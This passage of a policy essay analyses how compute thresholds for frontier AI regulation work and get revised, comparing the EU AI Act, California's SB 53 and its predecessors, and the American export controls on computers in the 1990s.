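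But every exemption requires test results from the provider and a decision from the Commission. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and the European threshold already covers more than that. Providers also lose some predictability, because they can calculate a model's compute before training but can't test the model until afterward. They therefore have to budget for duties that may never apply to them.

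California's SB 53 has no such procedure, so a developer cannot escape its duties by proving that a large model is harmless.

### Designation of models below the line

The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as having systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Only one of the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act concerns compute. The others include the number of parameters, the training data, the types of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users.

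*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a protein-design model that took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. The Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is general-purpose. That is open to doubt, because the usual test in its guidelines is whether a model can produce language, images or video. It would then have to find that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of far larger general models. If both conditions were met, designation would fill a gap that no general compute threshold can.

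Designation makes bunching less attractive to a developer whose model is dangerous, because stopping at 9.9×10^24 operations no longer guarantees an exemption from the duties. Developers of harmless models lose that guarantee too, though published criteria let most of them see that they are unlikely to be designated. The Commission also has to find out about models whose providers had no duty to notify it.

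Annex XIII also contains a notch, because the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

California lawmakers removed foundation models below the compute threshold from their bill, among other changes made to meet opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill shortly before it passed.

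### A second criterion

A law can apply duties only to models or companies that meet two tests instead of one. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a figure that lawmakers raised from $100 million during the same negotiations. These large developers must publish a risk framework, send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and give employees an anonymous way to report dangers.

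The revenue test exempts the companies for which a fixed cost would take the largest share of revenue. A $5 million expense is 1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 25 percent for one that takes in $20 million. The test is also predictable, because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A company can't avoid it by moving its research into a subsidiary, since the law adds up the revenue of all affiliates.

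Revenue, however, has little to do with what a model can do. A start-up that spent a billion dollars of investors' money on training but had no customers would escape the heavier duties. A company whose revenue rose from $400 million to $2 billion in a year would also escape them until the next January. The second test also leaves the notch at 10^26 in place for any company that already has the revenue.

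A law that joined the criteria with "or" instead of "and", covering models above a compute threshold or above a certain number of users, would miss fewer dangerous models but burden more harmless ones. Most thresholds set by American bank regulators use asset size, sometimes together with other measures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line*.

### Tiers of duty

Tiers replace one large step with several smaller ones, which goes part of the way towards the graduated duties that Kolber favours.

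Suppose a law replaces a $20 million step with four $5 million steps, far enough apart that no developer is near two at once. In the earlier model, each small step holds developers back over a range half as wide as the large step did, measured in orders of magnitude. If developers are spread evenly, the four steps together hold back twice as many developers as the large step did. But each developer gives up at most $5 million of profit to avoid a step, instead of up to $20 million, and the total loss falls by half.

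The evidence from banking fits this pattern. The 2019 rules added duties at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion in assets. The Cleveland Fed found new bunching of banks below $100 billion, where they first face federal stress tests and liquidity rules, and weaker bunching below $250 billion, where existing duties mostly become stricter. Too few banks were near $700 billion to study. Five banks crossed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it, so the new thresholds did not stop growth. But these numbers are too small to show much about how many banks held back.

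Giving lower tiers lighter duties is a mistake if the measure puts a risky company in one of them. Silicon Valley Bank was in the lightest of the new tiers when it failed in 2023, with a little over $200 billion in assets. The International Center for Law & Economics cites its collapse and those of two smaller banks as evidence that size is only a rough proxy for risk.

AI laws already use tiers to some extent. The EU has lighter rules for general-purpose models below 10^25 operations, and California has lighter rules for frontier developers with less revenue. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes tiers for audits, with a basic level for frontier AI in general and a more demanding one for the companies closest to the state of the art. Published tiers remain predictable, but adding tiers will put more developers near a line, and each of them will need an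 accurate count of its training compute.

### Thresholds on companies

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that frontier AI rules should apply to companies instead of models. A law could cover any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research and development, regardless of how much compute its models use.

Such a company would gain nothing from keeping one model at 9.9×10^25 operations, because its duties would not depend on that model's total. The law would also have covered Anthropic's 2026 models below 10^26 operations, if its spending was above the line. Brundage and colleagues give another reason to look at whole companies, which is that harm can come from poor security, bad decisions or a model used only internally, and testing one released model will not reveal these problems.

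The main drawback of a company-based rule is that it misses dangerous models from small companies, including models trained on a stronger model's answers. It can also burden a large company's harmless models unless the law specifies which duties apply to which models. Officials would have to define AI research spending, and companies could relabel some of it, much as French employers understated their headcounts. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say California still has choices to make as it puts SB 53 into practice, including which companies the law should cover.

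Laws can soften a company threshold by imposing duties only after a company has exceeded it for some time. American banks had to run the Dodd–Frank stress tests only after their assets had exceeded $10 billion for four quarters in a row, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog. Since a 2019 reform, some French duties begin only after a firm has exceeded the threshold for five consecutive years. These rules spare a company that crosses the line briefly. The same approach does not work for models, because a model's training compute never falls and waiting would only postpone its duties. A company's yearly spending does go up and down, so averaging it over two or three years would make the company's status more stable, but it would also delay coverage of a fast-growing developer.

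### Definitions that follow the state of the art

A law can also define frontier AI by comparison with other models. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its results across many tests of ability are "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly counts a general-purpose model if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Both definitions measure ability directly, so a developer can't escape them by reaching the same ability with less compute.

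The one-year lag makes such a rule more predictable. A developer planning a release in December 2027 has to compare its model with the best models of December 2026, whose scores it can already look up. It does not yet know how its own model will score. Under the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which has no lag, a competitor's release next month could also change the standard.

Brundage and colleagues accept that the lag has problems. If progress slowed, the rule would cover very few systems because few new models would beat the previous year's best, while a burst of progress would bring in many. A specialised model with dangerous skills could also score poorly on general tests. They acknowledge that imperfect proxies such as compute are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why laws use them.

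Models also leave the category as they age. A model covered in January may be more than a year behind by December, though it can still help a criminal just as much. Dropping older models makes sense for duties that help regulators learn about new abilities, but not for duties meant to prevent a particular kind of harm.

A compute threshold can also be relative. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, considered a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, whereas the total number of models above a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would reach 81 by the end of 2028. A steady number helps a regulator with a limited staff. But developers often keep their training compute secret, so a company might not know where the threshold was. If a rival trained a model with 10^28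 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and a new model trained with 5×10^26 would be exempt from the duties, however dangerous it was.

### Two nearly identical models

The complaint against a sharp threshold is that it treats nearly identical models differently. To see whether these devices answer that complaint, suppose two models have the same abilities, but one took 9.9×10^25 operations to train and the other took 1.01×10^26. Suppose also that any compute threshold is at 10^26.

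| Device | Model just below | Model just above |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption with a right to contest | No duties | Duties, unless the developer disproves the risk |
| The same, with designation below the line | No duties, unless the regulator shows the risk | Duties, unless the developer disproves the risk |
| Revenue test, both companies large | No heavier duties | Heavier duties |
| Tiers | Duties of the lower tier | Duties of the higher tier |
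| Company-based threshold, same company | Same duties | Same duties |
| Definition by test scores | Same duties | Same duties |

A company-based threshold treats this pair alike but separates two companies whose budgets differ by a dollar. A threshold based on test scores separates two models whose scores differ by a fraction of a point. Both move the jump in obligations from compute to another quantity, which is an improvement if that quantity tracks danger better. Tiers make the jump smaller, and a revenue test only limits which developers face it.

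A rebuttable presumption combined with designation comes closest to answering the complaint, because when the evidence is clear, the threshold determines only who has to produce it. If the evidence clearly shows that both models are dangerous, the regulator can designate the one below the threshold, and duties apply to both. If it clearly shows that both are harmless, the developer of the larger model can rebut the presumption, and duties apply to neither.

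The two models still end up with different duties when the evidence is unclear, as it may often be for new models, whose abilities nobody fully understands at release. Their duties will also differ if the regulator lacks the staff to examine models below the threshold, or if a small developer can't afford to contest the presumption.

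## Who may change a threshold, and how that power has been used

Tiers and rebuttable presumptions can soften a compute threshold, but the number still goes out of date unless somebody changes it. The European Union lets its executive change the number, subject to a veto. California leaves changes to its legislature, which a state department advises once a year. Neither has changed its number yet. American export controls on computers provide the longest record of officials revising a computing threshold. The government raised those limits seven times between 1994 and 2002.

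### The European Commission's power to amend

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when this is necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". The article's examples of what might make a change necessary are better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission would make the change through a delegated act, which can amend specified parts of an EU law without a new full legislative procedure. The article also lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators, so it could supplement the count of operations with test results.

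Article 97 sets out the checks on this power. Before adopting an act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by the member states. After adoption, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. An objection from either institution blocks the act, but they cannot amend it. If neither objects, the act takes effect. An objection from Parliament needs a majority of all its members, not just of those who vote. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power.

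Three to six months is fast for legislation, but if the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, it will fall by 23 percent in three months and 41 percent in six. Preparing the delegated act takes more time, but even a year in total would probably be faster than amending the AI Act itself, which took more than three years to negotiate.

By December 2026, 28 months after the Act entered into force, the Commission had still not used its quick procedure to change the threshold from 10^25, although Bertuzzi had reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it. The Commission may have felt little urgency, because it could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. It can also exempt or designate individual models without changing the threshold.

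The EU treaties also limit the Commission's power, because they allow delegated acts to change only the "non-essential" elements of a law. In 2012 the European Court of Justice annulled rules on patrolling the EU's sea borders because they involved political choices that belonged to the legislature. Moving the AI threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would probably be lawful, since the legislature expressly allowed the Commission to amend that number. A threshold so high that no model reached it would be easier to challenge, because it would come close to repealing the presumption.

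### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how to update three definitions. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, gives each definition a purpose. "Frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" should cover developers who are themselves at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover those with ample resources. The Department must take five things into account:

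1. Similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. It must align with a federal definition as far as that suits the purposes of SB 53.
2. The views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. Whether developers can tell before they train or deploy a model that the law will cover them.
4. How simple it is to determine who is covered.
5. Whether people other than the developer can verify the answer.

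The third and fourth considerations favour training compute over tests of ability, which can't be run until a model exists. The fifth is less clear-cut, because outsiders can test a released model themselves but usually have to rely on the developer for an accurate count of its training operations.

These considerations can conflict with the purpose of the definition. Anthropic has said that some of its 2026 models advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, which suggests that the present definition of "frontier model" misses some models it was meant to cover. Adding a capability test might cover them, but it would make the law harder to apply before a model is trained. The statute does not rank the considerations, so the Department has to decide how much simplicity to give up for better coverage.

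The list also omits how likely models of a given size are to be dangerous and how much the duties cost, the two factors that mattered most in the earlier calculation of the best cutoff. The Department can still consider both under its general instruction to assess evidence relevant to the law's purposes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September 2025 that more efficient training may reduce the compute needed for a catastrophic capability, and that the Department may recommend criteria based on what models can do.

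Much of the evidence will be old by the time any change takes effect. The California Department of Technology's first report is due by 1 January 2027, but the Department said it would review only public comments that arrived before 1 June 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face after that deadline, and Anthropic's statement about its training compute also came later. The Department can use later evidence that it finds itself, but the public could not comment on that evidence through this process.

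The threshold then changes only if the legislature acts, which the review does not oblige it to do. California bills usually take effect the following January, and an urgency clause, which brings a law into force sooner, needs a two-thirds vote (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If legislators adopted the first recommendations during 2027 without an urgency clause, the new threshold would apply from January 2028, 19 months after public comments closed. At the same eight-month halving time, an ability that took 10^26 operations in June 2026 would take about 1.9×10^25 by then.

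Singer and colleagues explain that SB 53 is partly meant to generate evidence for later laws. But its reporting duties produce evidence mostly about models above the threshold. To decide whether to lower the threshold, the Department needs to know about models below it, and developers have no duty to publish reports on those models.

California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a frontier model. If one state changed its threshold alone, a model could count as a frontier model in some of them but not others. That gives each legislature a reason to wait for the other two.

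### The powers that California lawmakers gave up

California nearly adopted a much faster procedure. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency update the range of models the bill covered by issuing regulations. According to the summary in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, a new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve those regulations before they took effect.

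In his veto message, Newsom called adaptability "critical" and said any framework had to keep pace with the technology. The power to update the bill's scope would have met part of that concern. His main objection was that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller dangerous ones, and the power would have met that objection only if officials had been willing and able to extend the law to those smaller models.

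An early version of SB 53, from July 2025, gave a similar power to California's Attorney General. It applied to "large developers", which it initially defined by the 10^26 threshold. From 2027 the Attorney General could replace that definition by regulation and update it every year, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If the Attorney General did nothing, the 10^26 definition would remain. The considerations guiding the Attorney General were nearly the same five that now guide the Department of Technology.

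The July draft also limited the power. The Attorney General could keep the definition of the frontier current, but only new legislation could extend the law to developers with fewer resources or well behind the frontier. If the Attorney General concluded that those developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to send the legislature a proposal promptly.

By September lawmakers had removed the power and given the Department its advisory role instead. The committee's September analysis lists this among the changes to address opponents' concerns, along with the higher revenue threshold and the removal of independent audits. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless it was amended. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish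 Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's overall weakening to technology industry lobbying.

There was also a principled case against giving the Attorney General this power, because the same official enforces SB 53 in court and would have both decided which companies the law covered and sued those that broke it. A company in a dispute with the Attorney General might reasonably have feared that the definition would be written to cover it. This concern supports giving the power to another body, or requiring a second body's approval as SB 1047 did, but it is not a strong reason to leave every change to the legislature.

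New York's RAISE Act, in the version that passed both houses in 2025, gave no official the power to change its definition of a large developer. The July analysis of SB 53 counted California's flexibility on this point as an advantage, but California gave it up two months later.

### California's November 2026 recommendations

On 18 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to work out stronger AI safety rules, including a way to shut down dangerous models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The California Government Operations Agency consulted four outside experts and the state's emergency services office, and the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November.

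The report's main recommendation on scope is for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies, as the Governor of California announced. Companies would also have to undergo independent safety testing while training, developing and deploying their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

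Baseline standards for everyone would make the compute threshold less important, because a company that kept its models below 10^26 operations would no longer escape all duties, but they would not remove the need for a cutoff. A two-person company that adapts a small model to sort invoices is an AI company, and months of independent testing would cost it far more than the public would gain. Legislators would have to exempt such companies, scale the standards to the risk, or write standards light enough to apply to everyone. The first two options need a criterion, and compute would again be an obvious candidate.

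The recommendations do not change SB 53 by themselves. The next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when Newsom leaves office in January 2027 (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). The legislature could therefore receive the Department's first yearly review at the same time as a much broader set of proposals.

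One new bill would restore the kind of power that lawmakers removed in 2025. State senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December 2026, with Attorney General Rob Bonta among its sponsors. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers could devote to recursive self-improvement, and that the emergency services office would review and adjust the cap every quarter. The cap would restrict one kind of work rather than trigger reporting duties, so a badly chosen number could do more harm. Yet it would be easier to change than the threshold for SB 53's much lighter duties, which would still require a new law.

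### American export controls on computers

During the Cold War the United States restricted sales of powerful computers because foreign governments could use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. By the early 1990s the rules measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), whereas today's AI laws count the total operations used in training. The export rules treated a machine of 195 MTOPS or more as a supercomputer, and in 1994 the government raised that figure to 1,500.

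From 1996 the limits depended on the buyer's country. Close allies could buy almost any computer, while a few states, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost none. The most contested limits applied to a middle group that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Sellers needed a licence to export a computer above the limit to these countries, and at first the limit was lower for military buyers than for civilian ones.

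| Announced | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Months since the previous change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 | About 20 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 | 45 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 | 7 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 7 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 4 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 12 |
| April 2006 | New measure | New measure | 51 |

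Every revision was upward. The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months. The military limit rose 95-fold.

The government raised the limits mainly because ordinary computers kept getting faster. In 1995 it relied on a Stanford University study of which machines were already so widely available that controls could not stop their spread. By 1999 mass-market processors were reaching limits meant for supercomputers. Apple advertised a new desktop computer that year by boasting that the American government classed it as a weapon.

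Congress had meanwhile made the limits harder to change. In 1997, after a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained American computers without a licence, Congress required exporters to notify the government before selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to the middle group of countries. The president could raise that figure, but only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days. The wait was almost as long as the time between revisions. The 6,500 MTOPS limit announced in July 1999 took full effect in January 2000, and the administration announced its replacement on 1 February. Later in 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

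The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, repeatedly criticised the government's reasoning. In 1998 it found that the Stanford study had too little evidence for its conclusion that the machines were uncontrollable, and that neither the study nor the government had assessed how countries of concern could use them for military purposes. In 2002 it found that the president's justification for the increase to 190,000 MTOPS focused on how widely available such computers were and did not fully address their military uses, although the 1997 law required it to. The GAO added that the increase would let some countries buy machines they had struggled to build themselves.

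In December 2000 the GAO objected to the measure itself, calling the whole system ineffective because the limits applied to individual computers, while a buyer could link many slower machines into a cluster that exceeded them. Changing the number could not fix this. The government raised the limit twice more before replacing MTOPS in April 2006, after the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, had agreed on a new measure. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision floating-point operations and gives more weight to the specialised processors typical of supercomputers. The first limit was 0.75 "weighted teraflops", and the government has since had to raise it repeatedly too.

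This record shows that an executive with the power to change a threshold may use it often, but that a waiting period can take up most of the time for which the new threshold is useful. Frequent revisions can also be poorly justified. Officials could easily find out what was on sale and adjust the threshold to match, but estimating the military harm was difficult, and the GAO repeatedly found that they had not done it properly. They were also much slower to change the measure than the threshold. More than five years passed between the GAO's report on clusters and the end of MTOPS.

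The record is weaker evidence about whether an agency would ever lower a threshold. American computer makers wanted the limits raised because each increase let them sell more, so political pressure and technical progress both led toward higher limits. Better training methods may call for a lower AI threshold, which developers would have reason to resist. An AI regulator also could not follow the market as easily, because developers often keep a model's training compute secret, whereas anyone could look up the speed of a computer on sale.

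Bommasani and colleagues anticipated the problem with the measure, and in their California report they advised policymakers to create ways "not only to update specific quantitative values" but also to replace the metrics altogether. California's review allows both in principle, because the Department can recommend any kind of definition. In the EU, the Commission can add indicators to the compute threshold, but dropping compute entirely would probably require new legislation.

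### Who should decide a number that no fact dictates

The procedures differ in how much they rely on elected lawmakers.

| Procedure | Who decides | Test | Shortest usual time | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission | Reflect the state of the art | Three to six months after adoption | Parliament or Council can object |
| SB 53 | Legislature, on the Department's advice | Cover models and developers at the frontier | About a year after the advice | Ordinary vote and governor's signature |
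| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Attorney General | Cover well-resourced developers at the frontier | Yearly updates allowed | No extension to others without a new law |
| SB 1047 | State agency | Set by regulation | Time needed to make a regulation | Board must approve |
| Computer export controls after 1997 | President | Availability, military uses and national security | 180 days, later 60 | Report to Congress |

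Specialists can usually set a number without much democratic difficulty when a fact determines it. If a chemical explodes above 80 degrees, a safety agency can require factories to keep it cooler, and few people would expect a parliament to vote on the temperature. But a compute threshold is a fiat boundary, so two officials who agreed on all the evidence could still choose 10^25 and 10^26 because one cared more about preventing rare disasters and the other about sparing companies needless work. Voters can remove legislators who strike that balance badly, but they have much less control over a department or the Commission.

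This argument is strongest for changes that decide who has duties at all. Lowering a threshold tenfold can impose costs on companies the legislature never discussed, and raising it tenfold can remove protections the legislature promised. A small adjustment that serves the same purpose is less of a problem. Rounding a threshold or moving it by a fifth changes the duties of very few developers, and the earlier calculation suggests that a mistake of this size would do little harm.

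Leaving every change to the legislature also has a drawback, because the effect of a threshold that nobody updates still changes as methods improve and compute gets cheaper. A legislature that voted in 2025 to cover the most capable models may find by 2027 that its law covers a different group. An outdated threshold can therefore depart from what legislators intended as much as one that an official has changed, with no published decision for voters or courts to examine.

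Agencies also have to give reasons. An American court can set aside an agency's threshold if the agency cannot explain it, as the telephone case showed, but will uphold a legislature's threshold on almost any conceivable ground. Delegating the choice to an agency could therefore produce a threshold that is better explained but has less direct democratic authority. A duty to explain may not be enough, though, since under the export controls that duty was owed to Congress, and the threshold was raised even though the GAO found the justification incomplete.

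Legislators can reduce the conflict by deciding the question of values themselves and leaving the estimate to an agency. The instruction to "reflect the state of the art" leaves the Commission much of the choice, since it does not specify how far behind the best models the law should reach. An instruction to cover roughly the 15 most capable models would leave it much less discretion. The agency would still need judgment to rank the models, but other people could check its work against a stated aim. A precise enough instruction could even be a formula that changes the threshold without a new decision each time.

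SB 53's July 2025 draft came fairly close to this division of labour. It specified which developers the definition should cover, allowed but did not require the Attorney General to update it each year, and left any extension beyond frontier developers to the legislature. A similar clause with a clearer aim, administered by a body that does not also bring the lawsuits, would let California correct its threshold within months while still requiring a legislative vote before the law covered a new class of developers.

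## Which way to move a threshold, and by how much

An agency can keep a threshold up to date only if it knows which models the law is meant to cover, because the two usual aims require opposite changes. If the law is meant to cover the most advanced models, the agency has to raise the threshold as training runs grow. It has to lower the threshold if the law is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, because improvements in algorithmic efficiency mean developers need less compute each year to reach that level.

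### Three years from 10^25

Let T₀ be the present threshold, g the factor by which the largest training runs grow each year, and h the factor by which efficiency improves each year. After t years, a threshold that has kept its place relative to the largest runs is

T = T₀ × g^t

and a threshold that still marks the same level of ability is

T = T₀ / h^t

Suppose training runs grow fourfold and efficiency triples each year. After three years, the first formula would move a threshold of 10^25 operations to 6.4×10^26 and the second would move it to 3.7×10^23, about 1,700 times lower. A compromise at the geometric mean, 1.5×10^25, would be close to the original threshold and serve neither aim.

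Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. For efficiency, the table below uses the eight-month halving time given earlier and both ends of its plausible range.

| Assumed yearly growth in runs | Assumed halving time for compute needed | To follow the largest runs | To follow a fixed ability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 7.6 months (efficiency triples yearly) | 6.4×10^26 | 3.7×10^23 | 1,700 |
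| Fivefold | 8 months | 1.25×10^27 | 4.4×10^23 | 2,800 |
| Fivefold | 14 months | 1.25×10^27 | 1.7×10^24 | 740 |
| Fivefold | 5 months | 1.25×10^27 | 6.8×10^22 | 18,000 |

Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains changes the second answer by a factor of 25, but even at the slowest plausible rate, the two aims require thresholds that differ by a factor of hundreds. A regulator that knows its aim can therefore tell which way to move the threshold, even if it is quite unsure of the rates.

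At the illustrative rates, a threshold left at 10^25 for three years ends up 64 times too low for the first aim and 27 times too high for the second. A fixed threshold would be correct only for a law whose standard of danger rises over time. If the level of ability that a law targets rises each year by as much as an r-fold increase in compute would produce, the threshold should change by a factor of r/h a year. With h at 3, it should stay fixed only if r is also 3.

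There is some reason to let the standard rise. Companies can use the same models to repair their software, so a hacking ability that is dangerous in 2026 may do little damage in 2029. But nobody has shown that defences improve at the same pace as training methods, and defences against biological attack may improve much more slowly than those against hacking.

### What the two laws are for

The EU's AI Act mostly implies that the threshold should rise, because it ties both the threshold and the definition of high-impact capabilities to the state of the art. But Article 51's two examples of reasons to change the threshold fit different aims. More efficient hardware lets developers afford larger training runs, which matters if the threshold is meant to track the leading models, but it does not reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given ability. Better algorithms do reduce that number,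 which matters mainly if the threshold is meant to track a fixed level of danger. The Act's underlying concern with health, safety and fundamental rights also fits this second aim, since a model does not become safer when a competitor releases a stronger one.

California's SB 53 is more explicit. It calls for the yearly review to seek a definition that covers models at the frontier, and its findings leave dangerous but less advanced models to later legislation. The law's duties concern catastrophic risk, but its scope tracks the leading developers, whom Faegre Drinker's *California Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and More Developments* (2025) describes as companies "operating the largest and most advanced AI models."

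Even so, the direction is uncertain, because "frontier" can mean the largest models or the most capable ones. In 2023 the American threshold was about five times the compute used for GPT-4. If the largest training runs now use near 10^27 operations, as one participant in the current federal debate says, restoring that margin would put the threshold at 5×10^27, where it would cover no existing model. But some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a threshold meant to cover the most capable models would have to be lower than that. Setting the threshold at a fixed multiple of the largest training run works only while the most capable models also have the largest runs.

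A legislature that has both aims could write two thresholds. One, for reporting duties that help officials learn about new abilities, could follow the compute used to train the leading models. The other, for duties to prevent a particular harm, could follow the lowest amount of compute at which models can cause it. This second threshold would cover more models every year. At the illustrative rate it would fall from 10^25 to 1.4×10^22 in six years, and well over 200 models had already passed 10^23 at the time of the count described earlier. At some point the compute threshold would exclude few models, and the law would need another filter.

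### Rules for revising the number

In comments on the draft of California's expert report, LawAI, a legal research institute, recommended writing a law's purpose into the statute, reviewing definitions periodically, and naming a capable body to update them and giving it the information it needs. LawAI also proposed judging a definition by how well it tracks risk, resists circumvention, and stays clear and flexible, though no revision rule does well on all of these criteria.

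The simplest option is a fixed number with periodic review. Developers always know the current figure, and nobody needs data until the review. But the number becomes outdated between reviews. If runs grow fourfold a year, it is off by a factor of two after six months and by a factor of ten after 20 months. If the aim is to track a fixed level of danger and efficiency triples each year, those errors take about eight and 25 months. The regulator can partly offset this by setting the number for the end of the review period instead of the beginning. In the earlier example of an optimal cutoff, a threshold that was too high was far worse than one that was too low by the same factor. A regulator tracking a fixed level of danger with a yearly review might therefore start at a third of the number that is right on the first day.

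A threshold set at a fraction of the largest known training run, such as the tenth that Kumar and Manning considered, moves without a new decision. But it depends on one figure, which the developer of that run could keep secret or exaggerate. A developer that reported its largest run as three times its true size would triple everyone's threshold and might free its own smaller models from the duties. An audited figure from the previous year, published each January, would prevent most of this and let developers plan for the next twelve months. A training run that continued past January could still finish under a different threshold.

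Covering a fixed number of models, such as the 15 largest, gives officials a steady workload but makes each developer's duties depend on what its rivals build. A company that finished five variants of one large model could take five of the 15 places and push other companies' models out. Counting developers instead of models avoids that problem, but a merger between two covered developers would then impose duties on a company that previously had none. Neither version adjusts to the number of dangerous models. A 15-model rule would leave out at least 25 dangerous models if there were 40, and it would still cover 15 models if none were dangerous.

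CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American bills often use tests of compute cost or revenue as well as operations. The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed the legislature in 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $100 million in compute cost. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the distillation cost more than $5 million, so an employee who spent a few hundred dollars on distillation would not have brought a company under the law.

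A threshold set in dollars allows more operations as computing gets cheaper. If a dollar buys 30 percent more operations each year, a budget that pays for 10^25 operations today will pay for 2.2×10^25 in three years. That increase is much slower than the growth of the largest runs, and a threshold meant to track a fixed level of danger should fall, not rise. Developers know their budgets before they start training, but a company that owns its chips can charge itself a low price for using them, and a cloud provider can give a discount to a developer in which it has invested. The law would have to set a standard price per operation, which would turn the cost threshold back into a compute threshold that officials update as prices change.

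Under recalibration, a regulator tests models of many sizes for dangerous abilities, finds how much compute the dangerous ones took to train, and publishes a new threshold for the next period based on that amount. Of these rules, only recalibration directly measures how better training methods affect dangerous abilities. It requires test results and compute totals, including totals for models below the current threshold. A developer could distort the results by testing its models carelessly or by training them to do badly on the tests.

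Officials would also have to decide how rare a dangerous model should be at the threshold. In the earlier calculation, ability was the logarithm of compute plus a random term with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose tests show that models become dangerous at the average ability of models trained with 10^26 operations.

| Share of models at the threshold that are dangerous | Threshold (operations) |
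|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0×10^26 |
| 10% | 2.3×10^25 |
| 1% | 6.9×10^24 |

The same test results thus support thresholds that differ by a factor of up to 15. Setting the threshold at the lowest training compute of any dangerous model ever found would be even worse, because one unusually efficient model could bring hundreds of harmless ones under the law.

Automatic expiry ends the threshold on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This prevents a number from surviving only because nobody has changed it, but it also helps anyone who wants no law at all, since they need only delay the vote. A safer version would replace the expired number with a formula.

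| Rule | Data needed | Can a developer know its status before training? | Who could manipulate it | 10^25 after three years at the illustrative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, periodic review | None between reviews | Yes, until the next review | Companies that lobby the reviewers | 10^25 until someone acts |
| A tenth of the largest known run | Size of that run | Only if officials publish the number in advance | The developer with the largest run | 6.4×10^26 |
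| The 15 largest models | Totals for all leading models | No | A developer that trains many variants | About 6.4×10^26 if runs of all sizes grow alike |
| Training cost | Prices and accounts | Yes, roughly | Companies that own chips or get discounts | 2.2×10^25 |
| Recalibration against tests | Test results and compute totals | Yes, until the next recalibration | Developers that test badly, officials who choose the tests | 3.7×10^23 |
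| Automatic expiry | None until renewal | Yes, until the expiry date | Opponents who delay renewal | None, unless renewed |

### The dispute over a federal threshold of 10^25

In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed federal rules that include independent evaluation of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test resembles the company-based trigger in Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper.

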